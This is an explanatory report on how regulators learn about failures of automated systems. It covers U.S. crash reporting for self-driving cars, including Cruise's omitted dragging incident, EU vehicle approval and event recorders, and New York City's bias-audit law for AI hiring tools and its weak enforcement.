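Less serious crashes of automated driving systems go into monthly reports, generally if damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* concludes that the 2025 version kept the order's basic structure but significantly eased some duties.

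The longer deadline gives companies time to find out what happened, but Cruise didn't omit the dragging for lack of time. Its employees knew about it before they filed the first report, and they left it out of the second one too. The main drawback of the new version is that NHTSA may learn of a serious crash four days later than before, when witnesses remember less and the company may have changed the software.

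A company may claim confidentiality for only three items: the driving system's version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative. NHTSA still receives all three, but the public may be unable to read the narrative, where Cruise should have described the dragging.

NHTSA can fine a company up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a limit of about $139 million for a related series of violations. Cruise left its first report incomplete for 31 days. At the maximum daily rate, one violation of that length could bring a fine of about $864,000.

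Even honest reports can be hard to compare. NHTSA says companies have sometimes reported driver assistance as automated driving, and vice versa. Crash counts also mean little without the number of miles driven, which the order doesn't require companies to report. A company with 20 crashes in 10 million miles has a lower crash rate than one with five crashes in one million miles.

The order lasts three years, until April 2028. NHTSA has announced that it will propose a rule to make the reporting requirements permanent, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*. In a 2026 filing, the Department of Transportation still treated the 2025 order as the version in force.

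### Questions to Waymo and Tesla

NHTSA can also investigate incidents that companies don't have to report. In October 2025 it opened an investigation of Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, after video showed one of its cars driving around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 similar incidents. NHTSA asked Waymo for details of its driving system and these incidents, and asked whether it had an adequate software fix and planned a recall. Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 vehicles that December.

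The evidence came from people outside the company, including a school district with cameras on its buses. It didn't depend on a crash report, because driving past a school bus without hitting anyone isn't a crash. Without this outside evidence, NHTSA might have learned of the fault only after a car had hit a child.

In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into why Tesla had reported many crashes several months late. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection and said it had fixed the problem. An agency can find late reports by comparing the crash date with the filing date, but it needs another source, such as police records or complaints, to find crashes that a company never reported.

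### Approval before sale in Europe

American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, so NHTSA mostly acts after a vehicle is on the road. In Europe, an authority has to approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. The AI Act leaves vehicle assessment to this older system.

UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver does something else. The approval authority or its technical service audits how the manufacturer manages safety during development and use, checks its safety case, and tests the car on a track and on public roads. After approval, the manufacturer must monitor the system in use and report critical incidents, such as collisions, to the authority. The EU's own approval rules for fully driverless vehicles, in place since 2022, also combine an audit with reporting in service.

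The authority that receives a crash report in Europe can therefore compare it with what the manufacturer said before approval. If Cruise had gone through such an audit, an assessor might have asked what the car would do after hitting someone it could no longer see. But even then, the people involved might not have thought of a pedestrian thrown into the car's path by another vehicle.

### Recorders, reportable events and deadlines

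Many cars carry an event data recorder, which stores speed, braking and similar data around a crash in a standard form that investigators can read without relying on the manufacturer's summary. At the time of the Cruise crash, the American standard required only about five seconds of driving data before an impact and a fraction of a second of crash data after it. The dragging began 1.8 seconds after the impact, so a recorder that met only this minimum would not have recorded it.

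UN Regulation No. 157 requires a second recorder, which logs when the driving system switches on or off, detects a collision or begins an emergency manoeuvre. A similar record from the Cruise car could have shown the DMV that the car had started another manoeuvre after the collision. Investigators would still have needed Cruise's cameras to see the woman underneath.

The hypothetical hiring tool has no equivalent of either recorder, because the AI Act lets the provider decide most of what the tool logs. Its failures are also harder to notice than a crash. A pedestrian, a police officer or a tow-truck driver can tell that a car has hit someone, but a rejected applicant can't tell a faulty score from a fair one. A carmaker's five-day deadline for reporting a crash starts with an allegation, whereas the AI Act's duty to report a serious incident applies only after someone has found a likely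 causal link between the system and the incident.

Regulators could define reportable events for such software that don't require anyone to judge the cause. For example, a provider might have to report within five days any update that moves more than 5 percent of a fixed set of test CVs across the employer's cut-off. This check could run automatically after each update. The rule would miss faults in the tool from the start, and many reports would concern harmless improvements, but an authority would know when to ask for the old version before the provider deleted it.

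## Bias audits of hiring tools in New York City

Since July 2023, New York City has required an employer that wants to use a tool like the hypothetical one to have an outsider audit it for bias and to publish the results. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls the rule, Local Law 144 of 2021, the first of its kind in the United States. The law gives the auditor no right to see the tool or its data, so the auditor has to rely on the employer or the tool's provider to supply what it needs.

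### Who needs an audit, and who may do it

New York City's law places duties on employers and employment agencies but none on the providers of hiring tools. According to *Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024), this is mainly because most providers are based outside the city, which has no authority over them. The EU AI Act, by contrast, places most duties on the provider.

An employer is covered only if its tool "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits this to three situations: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides for itself whether it is covered. An employer that shortlists everyone who scores above 0.5 clearly needs an audit, but one that gives the same tool's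 score 30 percent of the weight and an interview 40 percent does not.

The auditor must be independent, which means it cannot have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and cannot work for the employer or the provider or have a financial interest in either. The employer can still choose and pay the auditor, as online platforms do under the Digital Services Act. Groves and colleagues heard that some employers had used another department of their own company for early audits, which the final rule appears to forbid.

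### The impact ratio

The auditor normally uses historical data, meaning records of how the tool treated real applicants. The records may come from several employers, but an employer that has already used the tool can rely on the audit only if it contributed its own. If there are too few records for a statistically significant result, the auditor may use test data instead. The published summary must then explain where the test data came from.

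The auditor uses these data to calculate each group's selection rate, which is the share of the group that advances. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose 600 men and 400 women apply for a job, and the tool shortlists 300 of the men and 140 of the women. The rates are 50 and 35 percent, so the impact ratio for women is 0.35/0.50 = 0.70. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations, such as Black women.

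American federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The employer in the example can keep using its tool as long as it publishes the 0.70, but it could still face a discrimination claim under other laws. Illinois goes further and has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026 (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

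The employer must post a summary on the jobs section of its website with the date of the audit, the source of the data, and the numbers, rates and ratios for each group. It doesn't have to send the audit to the city. It must also tell applicants at least ten business days in advance that it will use the tool. AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*, which reproduces the full rule, shows that employers need only explain how to request an alternative, if one is available, although some accounts describe a right to opt out.

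### What the ratio leaves out

The required calculations don't test whether the tool picks people who do the job well. A tool that shortlisted applicants at random would score close to 1.0 in a large sample. The provider's claim that its tool agrees with recruiters 85 percent of the time could be false without affecting the audit. The calculations also don't cover age or disability.

A low ratio also does not show why fewer women advance. The tool might score women's CVs lower than equally good CVs from men, or the women who applied might have had less of the experience the job required. An auditor could check by testing the tool with pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's gender. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) allows this because it defines a bias audit as including, but not limited to, a test of disparate impact. But the law does not require the paired test,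 so an employer that wants only to comply has no reason to pay for it.

For tools that give scores, the audit measures the share of each group that scores above the median, which can hide a large difference among the highest scorers. For example, if 500 men and 500 women apply, and 260 of the men and 240 of the women score above the median, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers, and 70 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 30/70, or 0.43.

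The ratios are unstable for small groups. In one of the department's examples, three of four Pacific Islander men score above the median, which gives them a ratio of 1.00. If only two did, the ratio would be 0.67. An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. This avoids some of these unstable ratios, but the smallest groups often go unexamined as a result.

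Missing information about applicants is a more common problem. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected the 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. In 83 percent of them, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. Auditors leave these applicants out of the ratios and report only how many there were.

The table shows how much this could matter in the example. It also includes a case where the audit data leave out applicants the tool rejected because of a career gap.

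| What the audit counts | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who applied | 300 of 600 | 140 of 400 | 0.70 |
| The same, plus 100 people of unknown sex who were all rejected women | 300 of 600 | 140 of 500 | 0.56 |
| The same, plus 100 people of unknown sex who were all shortlisted women | 300 of 600 | 240 of 500 | 0.96 |
| Only CVs that reached the model, after a rule had rejected 30 men and 80 women for career gaps | 300 of 570 | 140 of 320 | 0.83 |

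Gerchick and colleagues used the method in the second and third rows to calculate how wrong the published ratios could be. In the worst case, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of sex and race as the others, the figure fell to 28 percent.

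### What the auditor gets to see

The last row of the table describes a mistake that an auditor might not notice. The city's rule bases the selection rate on everyone who applied, so the data should include people rejected for career gaps. If the provider exports only the CVs its model scored, the auditor needs the code or the employer's own list of applicants to discover that some are missing. Cen and Alur point out that the rules don't specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm or what evidence to collect.

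Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023. One auditor said getting the provider's cooperation was one of the biggest obstacles for clients, and described having to be aggressive to get the data. Two others said confidentiality agreements between employers and providers had blocked access. Some clients held back data at first and gave full access only after early results indicated a problem.

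Providers worried that audits would expose proprietary systems and sensitive data. The concern about proprietary systems is weak for this kind of audit, because an auditor can calculate the ratios from each applicant's sex, race and result without seeing code or weights. The concern about sensitive data is more serious, but auditors don't need names or CVs, and many already work through an API or database that gives them only the relevant records.

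An auditor told Groves and colleagues that someone acting in bad faith could easily pick records that gave "stellar results". The rules let employers exclude data, such as records from a particular period, as long as they disclose the exclusion. Some audit clients had no data on sex or race. One assumed that half its applicants were women because about half of Americans are.

Some published audits reveal almost nothing about the tool. Gerchick and colleagues found that 16 percent of the audit reports used test data, including one whose auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. That audit couldn't detect bias in the tool, because the tool hadn't produced the scores. When auditors pooled historical data, readers often couldn't tell how much of it came from the employer that posted the audit.

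### Few published audits

In the autumn of 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents as part of the study *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024). They acted like job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. After checking the results and writing to the employers, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit.

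These numbers don't give a rate of compliance, because nobody outside the companies knows how many of them the law covers. An employer without a published audit may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool is exempt, or may be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". The sample consisted largely of companies that hire Cornell graduates. The students didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers send applicants later.

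Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere. Another employer published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered.

The employers may well be right, because the definition is narrow. When the city was drafting its rules, providers and hiring platforms argued that the law was too broad and burdensome. Civil society groups warned that the "substantially assist" test would let employers exempt themselves, but the city kept it. Earlier, when the council passed the law, Freedberg, Ray and Paretti, lawyers who represent employers, predicted in *New York City Enacts Law that Hinders Use of Automated Tools* that it would make many tools "challenging, if not infeasible" to use.

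A covered employer may still prefer not to publish its audit. A bad ratio could help an applicant sue, and the city doesn't protect employers that publish from such claims. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and a discrimination case can cost much more. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of an employer that took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though the employer may have stopped using the tool.

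If employers withhold bad results, the published audits will look better than the tools in use. Only 9 of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues later found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 percent of audits. The two findings are compatible because one audit can contain dozens of ratios, and a single low one puts it in the 53 percent. But even the later sample contains only what employers, providers and auditors chose to make public.

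### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. It called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations when they checked the same companies.

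*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, describes problems with the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the way companies posted the results. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, a consultancy that sells such audits and stands to gain from stricter enforcement. The city department that enforces the law had a formal procedure for checking compliance and could have consulted the city's technology office, but it had hardly used either. All 32 companies reviewed had published something, so the review doesn't show how many other companies wrongly published nothing.

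The department relied mainly on complaints but received few. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an IT company's blog post, reports two in two years. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's helpline, 75 percent of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that was allegedly breaking the law. Even with a working helpline, few rejected applicants could tell whether the law covered the employer's tool.

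Sources disagree about how much the department could have done on its own initiative. Wright and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the law gives it no proactive powers of investigation, whereas the Comptroller found that it may look for violations without a complaint. The Comptroller's view is more convincing, at least for basic checks, because anyone can read a public website and ask an employer why it has posted no audit. It is less clear whether the department can force a company to hand over records. Its commissioner can issue subpoenas, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), but the law firm describes this power in connection with consumer protection and doesn't discuss its use against employers under Local Law 144.

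The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to direct complaints properly, check that employers renew their audits each year, and make more use of interviews, system documentation and demonstrations of the tools. A demonstration could expose a hidden rule against career gaps, which the published ratios would not show.

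However, the department refused to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, to research why it received so few, or to investigate all 17 potential violations. An employer that wrongly treats itself as exempt would therefore still have little reason to expect to be asked for a demonstration.

That policy may have changed since Sam Levine took over the department in 2026. He previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and WilmerHale expects more aggressive enforcement under him. The department now has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, and algorithmic decision-making is among its priorities. WilmerHale advises companies to list the hiring tools they use and to decide which records they would preserve if the department contacted them. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of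 how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees.
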